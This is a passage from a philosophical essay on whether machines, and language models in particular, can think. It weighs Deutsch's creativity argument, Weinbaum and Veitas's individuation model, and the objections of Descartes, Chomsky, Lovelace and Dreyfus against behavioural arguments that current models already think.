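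Deutsch asked Pinker to imagine a machine built in 1900 to find out how the world could have as much electricity as people wanted by 2000. Nobody would have listed the properties of uranium as a relevant topic, but a machine that could not think about uranium would have missed nuclear power. Pinker grants that a creative machine needs unlimited access to knowledge, but he attacks the argument at its weakest point by asking why the machine's goals can't stay fixed, as a thermostat's do. Deutsch answers that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar power, and that it needs values it can change to make that choice, or it will reach a dead end.

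Pinker's argument is stronger here. Steam and solar power are means of producing electricity, and a machine could change its view of which to use many times while electricity remained its only goal. Deutsch needs a case where the final aim has to change. The best examples are people who give up wealth, country and even their lives for ideas they met in middle age. These examples show that humans can revise their aims very deeply, but not that a machine must be able to do so before it can discover anything.

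### Programs that guess and check

Programmers have long written programs that produce guesses, test them and keep the ones that work. Why isn't that conjecture and criticism? In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch a version of this question about a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it.

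Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for producing suitable behaviour in places the animal has never seen. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on the same kind of program, which would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. A person telling a story about that wolf needs far less sophisticated programming, yet creates something. Whether the next wolf would do the same thing can't be a test of thinking, because Deutsch also allows that a thinking program might be fully deterministic, in which case an exact copy in the same situation would think the same thoughts. His point about the source of the knowledge is more useful, because evolution put the knowledge into the cat, whereas the storyteller made some of it up.

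He also asks for more than guessing and checking. A thinker should be able to use a failed guess to make a better one, and its standards must be open to criticism as well. A program might make random changes to the clinic's rota, simulate a day and keep any change that shortens the average wait. It guesses and checks, but it never evaluates whether the average wait is the right measure. A programmer could add a second program that detects when shorter waits bring more patients back the following week and adjusts the measure, but the rule for adjusting it would then be fixed. However many levels the programmer adds, nothing in the system can change the top one.

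The same must be true of people if Deutsch is right that he is a computer program. His condition therefore has to apply to the ideas a program holds, and can't require that the rules it runs on change too. A guess-and-check program could in principle meet that condition if it also made guesses about all of its own standards. By the same reasoning, a language model does not fail merely because its parameters stay the same while people use it.

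Deutsch adds that, without running a thinking program, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. This unpredictability is a poor test for thinking, because many programs that nobody would call thoughtful share it. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can predict whether a program will ever stop.

### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch was using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, many times a day when Naval interviewed him. He had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good. But he said it "never was intelligent" and didn't understand what people told it or what it had just told them. He had asked for a picture of Socrates sitting among his friends, with Plato as a tall teenage wrestler. ChatGPT put Socrates on a sort of throne and later made Plato muscular and bare-chested, and Deutsch could not get it to put Plato's clothes back on. He thought even the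 worst human artist would have understood the request. He also ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and it tried to comply without understanding what he wanted.

These are weak tests of the language model. DALL-E, a separate program, drew the picture, so the fault may have been in DALL-E. Deutsch also said that existing systems could not use a failed conjecture to make a better one. That fairly described most chatbots at the time, but it no longer holds in general. Reasoning models learn from a failed attempt, though only within a single trace and often on problems with a definite answer.

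His main view has not changed. In Strange Loop's *David Deutsch*, a September 2025 interview, he explains why current systems differ fundamentally from genuine intelligence. Later that month, on 24 September according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

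Deutsch's apparent acceptance of a test is consistent with his 2019 essay, despite his argument that thinking can't be tested. The essay allowed that we would recognise a thinking machine when we saw one, and denied only that this ability would help anybody to build it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", which is why he cares about the story as well as the theory. Windows Central objects that a machine might solve quantum gravity and be poor at everything else, but Deutsch isn't measuring breadth. A bigger difficulty is that a model trained on scientists' accounts of their work could tell a convincing story that had little to do with what happened inside it.

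Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a test that would not depend on the machine's own story. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI*, explains that a model would get only the evidence Einstein had and would have to rediscover relativity. This test would be easier to judge, but the researcher running it would already have chosen the problem.

### What the new theorems show

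Deutsch made one testable prediction. He told Naval that he would be wrong if such systems proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but that he did not expect them to prove it "or anything like it". By May 2026, language models were solving problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, said he would have recommended one such result to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had written it. What counts as "anything like" the Riemann conjecture is debatable, but the prediction looks much worse now than when Deutsch made it.

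The results also cause a problem for his theory. He holds that all new knowledge comes from creative conjecture and criticism, and he told Naval in 2024 that people create mathematical knowledge the same way as any other kind, so he can't easily dismiss mathematics as a special case. If a model trained on checkable problems has produced new mathematical knowledge, then either it made creative conjectures or new knowledge can come about in another way. Either conclusion is awkward for him, though he could still say that a proof need not come with an explanation.

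His claim that training against a test cannot produce a thinker survives in a narrower form. In the best-documented cases, a person supplied the problem. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem. Solving it without further help was impressive, but Price chose the problem. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, and some scientific theories take much longer to confirm. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* recounts that ancient Athenians rejected the idea because the stars ought then to shift in the sky, and that nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Most astronomers had accepted the theory well before then because of what it explained. Developers who rewarded only answers confirmed by measurement could not have rewarded Aristarchus's theory for about two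 thousand years.

The strongest evidence against even the narrower claim comes from Deutsch's own account of human origins. Natural selection keeps whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who write symphonies and take vows of celibacy. The Deep Dish quotes a reader who expects the same of machines, because powerful enough reinforcement learning will select for creativity and agency. Deutsch can answer that natural selection never had a specification. But when he considers evolving a thinking program in a simulated world, he objects that it would cause terrible suffering and might end in a static culture, not that it would fail. A mind need not pursue the standard that shaped it, so training a model against a fixed objective doesn't settle whether the finished model has one.

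### The agent, the world and the reward

Weinbaum and Veitas ask how a thinker comes to exist at all, whereas Deutsch takes for granted a thinker with ideas and asks what it does with them. They criticize the model of agent, environment and reward behind Legg and Hutter's definition, and examine its assumptions.

The definition assumes that someone can say where the agent stops and the environment starts. This is easy for a chess program. It is harder for an embryo, which begins as a lump of similar cells, or for a language model that keeps notes in a file and reads them back the next day. Weinbaum and Veitas think that forming such boundaries may itself involve intelligence, and a definition that takes the boundary as given can't count it.

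They also object that in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment has a fixed character, which the agent can discover but not change. This is less of a restriction than they suggest. An environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done so far, so an agent can change its surroundings by damming a river or founding a hospital. Only the rule connecting actions with consequences stays the same, as most people would say the laws of physics do.

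Their complaint that the definition leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents is also too strong, because the environment may include any agent that a computer can simulate. But there is a real gap when the other agent is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so the environments it considers don't include one with a second AIXI, and two such agents could not model each other properly. Weinbaum and Veitas care about roughly this situation, where two parties meet without knowing each other's goals and the goals take shape as they interact.

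Weinbaum and Veitas's objection to the reward is stronger. They argue that giving the agent a universal goal that covers all others would not make the definition fully general, because any action that served some of those goals would harm others, and the agent would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Having a goal means taking a particular point of view. The definition assumes that point of view and measures how well the agent achieves the goal.

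Finally, the picture assumes that the agent already has a memory and can compute, although real agents acquire these abilities through evolution and development. A defender of Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they were not trying to explain this, just as a definition of height need not explain how children grow. Weinbaum and Veitas partly accept this point. They call their own notion complementary to the usual one and say that it addresses a different question, about what it means to *become* intelligent.

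### Individuation and the image of thought

Weinbaum and Veitas use two ideas from French philosophy to answer this question. Gilles Deleuze used the phrase "image of thought" for the habits that shape how people think about thinking before they start to argue. One such habit is to assume a thinker separate from a world of objects. Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, but experience seems to need somebody to have it. Kant held that the mind must first supply certain categories, which leaves open where the mind got them. Deleuze proposes asking how the thinker and the objects develop together, without assuming either at the start.

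Gilbert Simondon described how that might happen through individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. He starts with a situation full of tensions and treats an individual as a partial, temporary settlement of them, whereas people usually start with finished things and ask how they change. Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with an argument between two people, neither of whom can say in advance where it will end. If they agree on something, they share a view that neither held before, and that view limits what they can sensibly say next. Their remaining disagreements may restart the argument or undo the agreement.

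On Weinbaum and Veitas's account, a problem becomes clear only once it has a solution. For example, nobody could have described the problem that wings solve before animals flew. They therefore say that natural evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. Deutsch would disagree, because he argues that evolution has to move in small steps, each of which must leave a living organism. It could never produce a way to deflect asteroids, which strike too rarely for selection to act on. People can do it because an explanation lets them skip the intermediate steps. If he is right, a process can be highly creative and have no goal without being able to think.

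### A network without a goal

Weinbaum and Veitas use these ideas to build a model that starts with a large population of different elements, which might be neurons, cells or people. The elements at first affect one another more or less at random, and no group of them is yet an agent. By chance, some affect each other more than they affect the rest. The model also assumes that elements tend to form habits, so those whose states are already correlated interact more often. For example, when people who speak several languages meet in one room, those who understand each other keep talking and the other conversations stop, so groups form without anyone sorting them.

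Some groups become self-supporting, as in a living cell, where each process depends on others and helps to keep others going. Such a group has something to maintain, so things can be good or bad for it, and values arise from this process. Weinbaum and Veitas compare these values to a market price, which buyers and sellers reach by exchanging information, without anyone setting it. A group can also gradually replace its parts until little of the original is left, and Weinbaum and Veitas believe intelligence grows mostly in these half-settled groups. Once groups have settled, they become the elements of a new level, where the process repeats, with no limit in principle to the number of levels.

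The model does have a built-in preference for interactions that synchronise its elements, and Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge this bias towards order. But each link changes because of what happens at that link, without any score for the whole model, whereas every adjustment in training a neural network serves to reduce one overall error.

They want to measure how well a group coordinates, and for this they use two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, is the average number of bits needed to describe a state, so somebody who holds up a red or a green card with equal chance has an entropy of 1. Integration is

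I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

which is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group P. It shows how far the members' states depend on one another. Operational complexity, OC(P), is meant to show how many different things the group can do. To calculate it, one takes subgroups of every size up to half the group, works out how much each reveals about everybody else, averages this for each size and adds up the averages. For four people with cards, the formulas give the following values.

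| How the four people behave | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses independently | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, and each pair always matches | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always match | 3 | 2 |

The middle row is the kind of case Weinbaum and Veitas want to capture, where members coordinate without all becoming copies. But the top row contradicts their claim that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, because their formula gives such agents zero. They define the final measure of intelligence as some function of the two quantities without specifying the function, so the measure cannot rank the two pairs against the four copies.

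### What could count against it

A theory that attributes some intelligence to evolution, rivers and wars is hard to refute. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge several of the difficulties. Their measures show whether elements vary together but not whether they influence each other, so two clocks that follow the same radio signal would look integrated. The measures also leave out what the signals mean to the elements that exchange them, a serious omission in a theory about making sense of things.

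Some of their claims could still be tested. They expect the measure to change as a system develops, and not necessarily to peak once it has settled down. Researchers could choose a function, record a neural network's internal states at many points during training, and check whether the value rises and then falls, and whether it is high when the network is acquiring new abilities. If the values had nothing to do with what the network learned, the measure would be wrong, though defenders could blame the choice of function and keep the theory.

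A simulation would test the theory more directly. It would give the population the habit-forming rule but no overall goal, and show whether new levels kept appearing or the population settled into a few rigid groups. Weinbaum and Veitas had not built one in 2015, and they listed as an open question whether truly open-ended systems are possible in practice. Other researchers have since defined open-endedness formally, in terms of what an observer finds new and can learn from, which would at least clarify what such a simulation had to produce.

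## The case that a rule-following machine cannot think

Deutsch, Weinbaum and Veitas all allow that a thinking machine may be possible, even if nobody yet knows how to build one. An older line of argument is that no machine can think, because machines only follow rules. René Descartes made one such argument in 1637, and later critics added others based on originality, judgement and how living things use what they find around them.

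### Descartes's test

Descartes knew about clocks and the water-driven statues in royal gardens, and he thought animals were machines of the same general kind. In the *Discourse on the Method* he imagined a machine that looked exactly like a person and gave two ways to tell the difference. First, its makers might get it to speak, so that it asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another. But he did not believe it could vary its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest person can do. Second, the machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

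Both tests rest on the argument that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of situation, and life presents too many kinds for any machine to cover. People cope because they have reason, which Descartes called "a universal instrument that can be used in all kinds of situations" (translation quoted in *What does it Mean to Reason?*). He concluded that reason is not a mechanism.

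Descartes's claim about parts was false. Turing showed in 1936 that one machine with a fixed set of parts can carry out any computation, given the right program. Descartes had only claimed that a machine with enough parts was impossible in practice, so better engineering could always prove him wrong. Language models now do much of what he thought no machine could do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as among the first artefacts to produce long, new and fitting text on a wide range of subjects. Descartes's second test was always weaker, because failing at one thing doesn't show a lack of knowledge of another, as with a brilliant surgeon who can't sing in tune.

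### Chomsky and speech that nothing causes

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived Descartes's observation about speech but not his belief in a soul. Chomsky's "creative aspect of language use" has three features, which must occur together. Speech is unbounded, since people constantly say things they have never heard before. It is free of stimuli, since nothing in the surroundings causes a particular remark. It is also appropriate, since other people recognise the remark as fitting. Words picked at random have the first two features, but they are nonsense. A smoke alarm sounds at the right moment, but it has only one message and smoke causes it.

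Chomsky's best illustration comes from his 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response under the control of stimuli. Skinner suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some subtle property of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person could have said instead that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or have brought up last summer's camping trip. We can always name a stimulus after hearing the remark, but because we could not have named it beforehand, naming it does not explain the remark.

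He then split the problem in two. The theory of computation explains how a finite brain can produce endless sentences, but he thinks it is a mystery why a person chooses one of them on a given occasion, and that it may remain one. The choice seems neither determined nor random, and science has no third kind of explanation.

### Carchidi's case against language models

Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, applies Chomsky's three features to language models. He argues that stimuli control the models, because a model given text always produces a likely continuation and never decides to stay silent or start a conversation. In his view, the models are unbounded only in a weak sense, since they combine words endlessly without using them to express thoughts. He considers their replies appropriate only in the way a good tool is, because developers trained them to give answers people would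 approve of. He concludes that language models are not language users in Descartes's sense, though he grants that a silicon machine could be one in principle.

*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, a manuscript that cites work up to May 2026, extends the argument to agents, meaning language models that act through tools. The title adapts Chomsky's remark that a machine may be impelled to act but can't be inclined to, whereas people are often inclined but not impelled. One of the manuscript's examples is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days the agents had written over 120,000 posts, including some about forming unions and founding a religion. But a person had to register each agent and tell it what to post about, and a timer prompted it to take part at intervals.

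The manuscript also describes an OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture as an output forced by its input, and says this would be true even if the model understood that the disproof was correct. By this standard, a model that had new ideas and understood them would still be unfree. The argument is therefore about freedom, and it rules out machine thinking only if thinking must be free in this sense.

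The argument also uses "stimulus" in two ways. Chomsky argued against Skinner that nobody could predict from the painting which remark a person would make, whereas the claim about language models is that anybody can predict that some output will follow an input. A model does about as well as a person by Chomsky's standard, since someone who has seen only the prompt usually can't predict the reply. A witness under questioning in court does about as badly as the model by the other standard, because some answer will predictably follow each question.

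A developer can run an exact copy of a model on the same input with the same random numbers and normally get the same reply. Nobody can copy a person and repeat the conversation, but that is not evidence that the copy would say something different.

Carchidi's doubt that models express thoughts rests partly on research from 2023 and 2024, which found that models judged grammar unreliably and could learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language has. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that in one such study every impossible language was harder for the models to learn than English, and that people in an earlier experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real one. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 a question that critics had used against models, which was whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical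 if "glart" can mean both an alien creature and the action of pleasing. It gave the answer the critics had wanted and added a sensible caveat about how the verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald admit that one prompt proves little and that they were not sure of the answer themselves.

*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, argues more directly that use is what counts and that the models plainly use language well. This is a good reply to anyone who says that models only parrot text, but Carchidi can accept it, because a machine can use language skilfully without choosing when to speak.

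That choice is the best part of his case. People change the subject, refuse to answer and call someone for no particular reason. An agent on a timer can start an exchange without a fresh prompt, but the manuscript counts the timer as a stimulus. By that standard, a person's alarm clock and hunger ought to count too, and nobody would ever act without a stimulus. A fairer test would be whether a system ever takes up a subject that nobody gave it and stays with it for reasons of its own.

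### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised a different objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She suggested that the engine might one day compose elaborate music, but she wrote that it had no pretensions to "originate anything", because it could do only what we know how to order it to perform. If originating something means going beyond one's orders, such a machine never originates anything.

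Turing gave two answers. In the first, he took the objection to mean that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought people wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what the program will do.

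The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace's* calls this reading of Lovelace "peculiar", with good reason. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so it doesn't tell us where a chess computer's move came from. The same move may astonish a beginner and bore a grandmaster, and even a pair of dice can surprise a gambler.

Turing's second answer was much better. He proposed writing a simple program that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Turing recognised that the idea of a machine that learns sounds paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the more temporary rules, and compared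 this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while the laws made under it change.

This is close to modern practice. The developers of a language model know how to order a network to adjust its parameters so that it predicts text better. They don't know how to order it, step by step, to explain a biopsy result to a frightened patient, but it can do that anyway. Taken literally, Lovelace's sentence is no longer true of computers. One can still defend the objection by saying that the skill came from the people who wrote the training text. Turing answered that too, by asking how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed that a teacher planted.

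The remaining part of the objection is about aims. Developers choose what a model's training rewards, even though they don't choose its sentences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) holds that Lovelace's point about originality still matters for learning machines, and it does if the point is read as one about aims.

### The regress of rules

A third argument comes from Kant's remark that rules can't fully govern their own application. Suppose a clinic tells its receptionist to send urgent cases to the front of the queue. She needs to know what counts as urgent, so the manager adds a rule that chest pain does. Then a man arrives whose chest hurts because he walked into a door. The manager adds an exception for injuries, but the next patient walked into a door because heart trouble had made him faint. Each new rule creates new cases that somebody has to judge.

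In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argued that if applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever begin. At some point a person must simply see that a case fits the rule, and Kant called this ability judgement. He thought people could improve it with practice, but that nobody could teach it as a set of instructions. A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still misapply them to a patient. Someone who believes that a machine has only rules will conclude that it has no judgement.

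The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a criticism of AI research in a 1965 report and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His main concern was how a program could tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse race normally looks at the horse's age and past results. But it could also matter that the horse is allergic to a plant near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact could be decisive in some situation, and a program can't check all of them. A rule for picking out the relevant ones would have to depend on the kind of situation, so the program would need another rule to recognise the situation, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, skills and needs, which make some things stand out to them as important.

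He was largely right about the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote facts and rules by hand. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected millions of common-sense statements, such as that people stay dead once they die, but still did not produce a program with ordinary common sense.

The regress proves less than he wanted. It shows that neither a person nor a machine can apply every rule by consulting another rule. At some point, the brain or the circuits must respond without consulting one. When a processor receives an instruction to add two numbers, for example, its wiring produces the sum without looking up a further rule. The existence of judgement therefore shows that thinking doesn't consist entirely of consulting rules, and a machine could meet that condition as well as a brain.

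Trained networks take relevance into account without a written rule for it. A typical language model computes, for every token, how much to draw on each earlier token, and training sets the parameters that determine these amounts. In a passage about the man who fainted, the model can give "heart" more influence than "door".

In a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks might avoid the regress, but asked why the patterns they learn should be the ones people find relevant. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and people notice the ones that suit their bodies and purposes. John Zech and colleagues reported an example of this problem in 2018. They found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than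 another, this helped the networks predict the diagnosis, but they generally did worse on images from hospitals not included in their training data. Larger and more varied training data reduces such errors, so this problem is a matter of degree, whereas the original regress was supposed to be absolute.

### Uses that nobody could list

In a 2022 paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman based the argument on possibilities rather than rules. The paper centres on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism's surroundings present to it. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or scrape putty off a frame. Kauffman often tells a story about engineers trying to build a tractor with an engine so heavy that it broke every chassis they tried. Then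 somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. A full list of the engine block's parts and properties would not have included this use.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because new uses depend on purposes and situations that don't exist yet. In their view, algorithms can work only within a space of possibilities that somebody has already defined, while organisms keep finding uses outside any such space. They conclude that no amount of computing power would let an algorithm match an organism's general intelligence.

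The impossibility of a complete list of uses doesn't show that a rule-following machine cannot think. No algorithm can list every truth of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, but a simple program can print true statements of arithmetic forever. Similarly, a program might keep finding new uses for engine blocks, even though neither it nor any person could find them all.

The space for a language model consists of sequences of tokens, and developers fix the tokens in advance. This limits the uses it can describe for a screwdriver about as much as the alphabet limits a novelist's plots. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could still make the more interesting argument in their paper, that a description of a use means something only to a creature that wants to do something with it. An organism, like the self-supporting groups in Weinbaum and Veitas's model, has to keep itself going, and it has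 goals because it would die if it didn't.

### Rules for a mechanism and rules for its thoughts

All four arguments start from the rules that govern a machine and infer a limit on what it can think. Turing identified what is wrong with this step when he discussed people. Some of his opponents argued that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch someone, they squeak". A person knows a rule of conduct and can decide to obey it, whereas a law of behaviour describes what happens to a body whether or not anybody knows about it. Rules of conduct can't cover every occasion (the red and green lights might come on together), but this is no evidence that our bodies aren't governed by laws of behaviour.

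Our failure to find laws that govern human behavior doesn't show that there are none. Turing wrote a short program for the computer at Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anybody to work out from its output what it would return for a number they had not tried. Chomsky is right that we can't predict what someone will say about a painting, but we couldn't have predicted the output of Turing's rule-following program either.

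The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, shows how simple rules can produce behaviour that isn't written into them. It is played on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. Every other square is dead at the next step. A certain pattern of five live squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without applying the rules to every square. People have built working computers inside the game out of gliders and other patterns.

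Brains also seem to follow fixed rules. A neuron fires when chemical and electrical conditions make it fire, and the laws of physics behind this are not about hospital queues. The doctor's neurons obeyed those laws while she asked whether waiting time was worth measuring. A language model's fixed rules are for multiplying and adding numbers. They don't specify what to conclude about queues, so knowing that the machine obeys them doesn't tell us whether its conclusions are mechanical in the everyday sense of rigid and unthinking.

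Futrell and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to language. They argue that training a network on strings of text does not mean it can represent only strings, just as learning to talk from sounds does not mean people can represent only sounds. They borrow Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which helps us explain and predict a system even if it matches no single part of the mechanism. For example, you have probably always believed that the moon is not made of cheese, although no single spot in your brain is likely to contain that belief.

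Some critics reject the distinction between levels. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, argue that hand-written logic programs are a special case of machine-learning models, and that both are algorithms whose behaviour we can explain without mentioning understanding. But if hand-written programs are the special case, their limits need not apply to the wider class, just as the limits of squares need not apply to all rectangles. And explaining every movement of a doctor's hand through physics would not show that she failed to understand what she was writing. Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, come closer to describing how trained networks differ from ordinary software. Engineers can check ordinary software against a specification, whereas the rules behind an AI model's behaviour are "hidden or only weakly observable".

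The reply from levels shows that a rule-governed mechanism might think, but a pocket calculator is also rule-governed, so the reply can't establish that any particular machine thinks. Good output doesn't establish it either. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes a small language whose sentences could all come from a few rules for combining words or from a hundred separate entries, one for each sentence. A listener who heard only the sentences could not tell which method the speaker used. To find out how a network produces its sentences, researchers have to look inside it.

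### What needs restating for trained networks

Descartes aimed his claim about fixed arrangements of parts at clockwork, and no version of it applies to a machine that learns. The appeal to causes in Chomsky's version also fails. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* argues that even a complete map of a speaker's physiology would not explain why the words suited the occasion. That may well be so, but then a complete map of a network's arithmetic would not explain why its words suited the occasion either, and it would give us no reason to call the network's words mechanical and the speaker's free. Anyone who wants to keep that contrast has to hold, as Descartes did, that physical law does not govern human speech. Carchidi's observation that language models run only when somebody starts them does not depend on these arguments.

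Lovelace's objection is sound for software whose programmers know every step, such as a program that draws up a clinic's rota. For trained networks, the objection has to be about who chose their aims. But a trained network does not necessarily pursue what its training rewarded, just as people do not pursue only what natural selection rewarded.

The regress of rules was a very good argument against one research programme, the attempt to write intelligence down as explicit facts and instructions. It can't show that trained networks don't think, because they don't consult such instructions to judge a case. Dreyfus later asked whether a network without a body or needs will find the same things relevant as we do. That question is still reasonable, and researchers can answer it by testing networks on unfamiliar cases, as Zech and colleagues did.

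Although large language models already existed when Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's paper appeared, its claim about predefined spaces best fits older systems, in which a programmer lists the objects and what one can do with them. A language model has a predefined set of tokens but no predefined set of uses. Their claim about organisms holds up better, because a system can contain very rich patterns and still have nothing at stake. Their argument about predefined spaces does not settle whether thinking requires having something at stake. Even if thinking does require this, rule-following is not the obstacle, because a robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts would have something to lose, and its processor would follow rules as strictly as any other.

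## The case that current AI systems already think

Even if following rules is no obstacle to thinking, we still need a positive reason to believe that any particular machine thinks. Several writers hold that we already have one for language models. The journalist James Somers, in his New Yorker essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" (2025), argues that the models understand things and that understanding is a kind of thinking, but he does not believe they have an inner life. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger claim, that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", with beliefs, desires and plans.

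People who hold such views argue that language models behave as thinkers do, that researchers who look inside the models find something that works like thoughts, and that most of the abilities sceptics demand of a thinker are missing in some people too.

### Judging machines as we judge people

We decide that other people think by talking to them and watching what they do, and Cappelen and Dever say we should judge chatbots the same way. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, in their view, it understands the question and tells you. If it names the wrong author for a book and you correct it, it admits the mistake and changes its answer. Cappelen and Dever treat these as observations anyone can make without a theory of the mind.

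The rest of their argument gets from these observations to a whole mind, by steps that most of us would accept for a person:

- Anyone who understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anyone who reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
- Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anyone who intends something has it as a goal.
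- Anyone who can choose actions to reach goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever argue that school exams make sense only if right answers are evidence of knowledge, so anyone who accepts that Claude answers questions but denies that it knows anything must explain why machines are different. One possible reason is that words can mean something the speaker doesn't mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which criticises their view, gives the example of a doctor who accidentally says something other than what they meant. But such slips are rare in someone who usually means what they say, so they can't explain how a machine gets thousands of answers right.

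Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, also argue from behaviour, though their conclusion is about general intelligence. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they define this as breadth plus depth, and do not require perfection. They cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be. (The conversations lasted five minutes, and the model did this well only when the researchers gave it a character to play.)

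Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the comment relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Cappelen and Dever avoid this objection because they treat behaviour only as evidence of thought. Suppose we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt his guilt. They reason the same way about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them. The story shows only what we already knew, that good answers could mislead us.

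Cappelen and Dever also think the evidence is extremely good, because people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. Hardly anyone mistakes a neighbour for a machine or credits a refrigerator with beliefs, so they would put our accuracy at well over 99%. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, did not fool people for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program replied "this is ridiculous" after four sentences.

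This record is less impressive than it looks, because until recently everything that could hold a long conversation was a human being, so nobody had much chance to get it wrong. A shopkeeper who checks coins by weight may be right 99 times in 100 for years, until somebody makes discs of the right weight. Developers adjust a language model until it writes what people would write, so it might well sound like a thinker whether or not it is one. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this difficulty but answer that we also recognise minds in fictional creatures that look nothing like us. However, an author decides which characters in a story have minds, so our success with fiction doesn't show that we would be right about a new kind of machine.

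Behaviour is still important evidence. A fake coin only has to match a real one in weight, but a model has to answer questions that nobody has asked before, which is harder to do without working anything out. So a model's answers are fairly good evidence that it has whatever a good answer requires, such as some ability to reason. They are much weaker evidence that it wants to help, since a machine could presumably give the same answers without wanting anything.

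### Looking for thoughts inside the network

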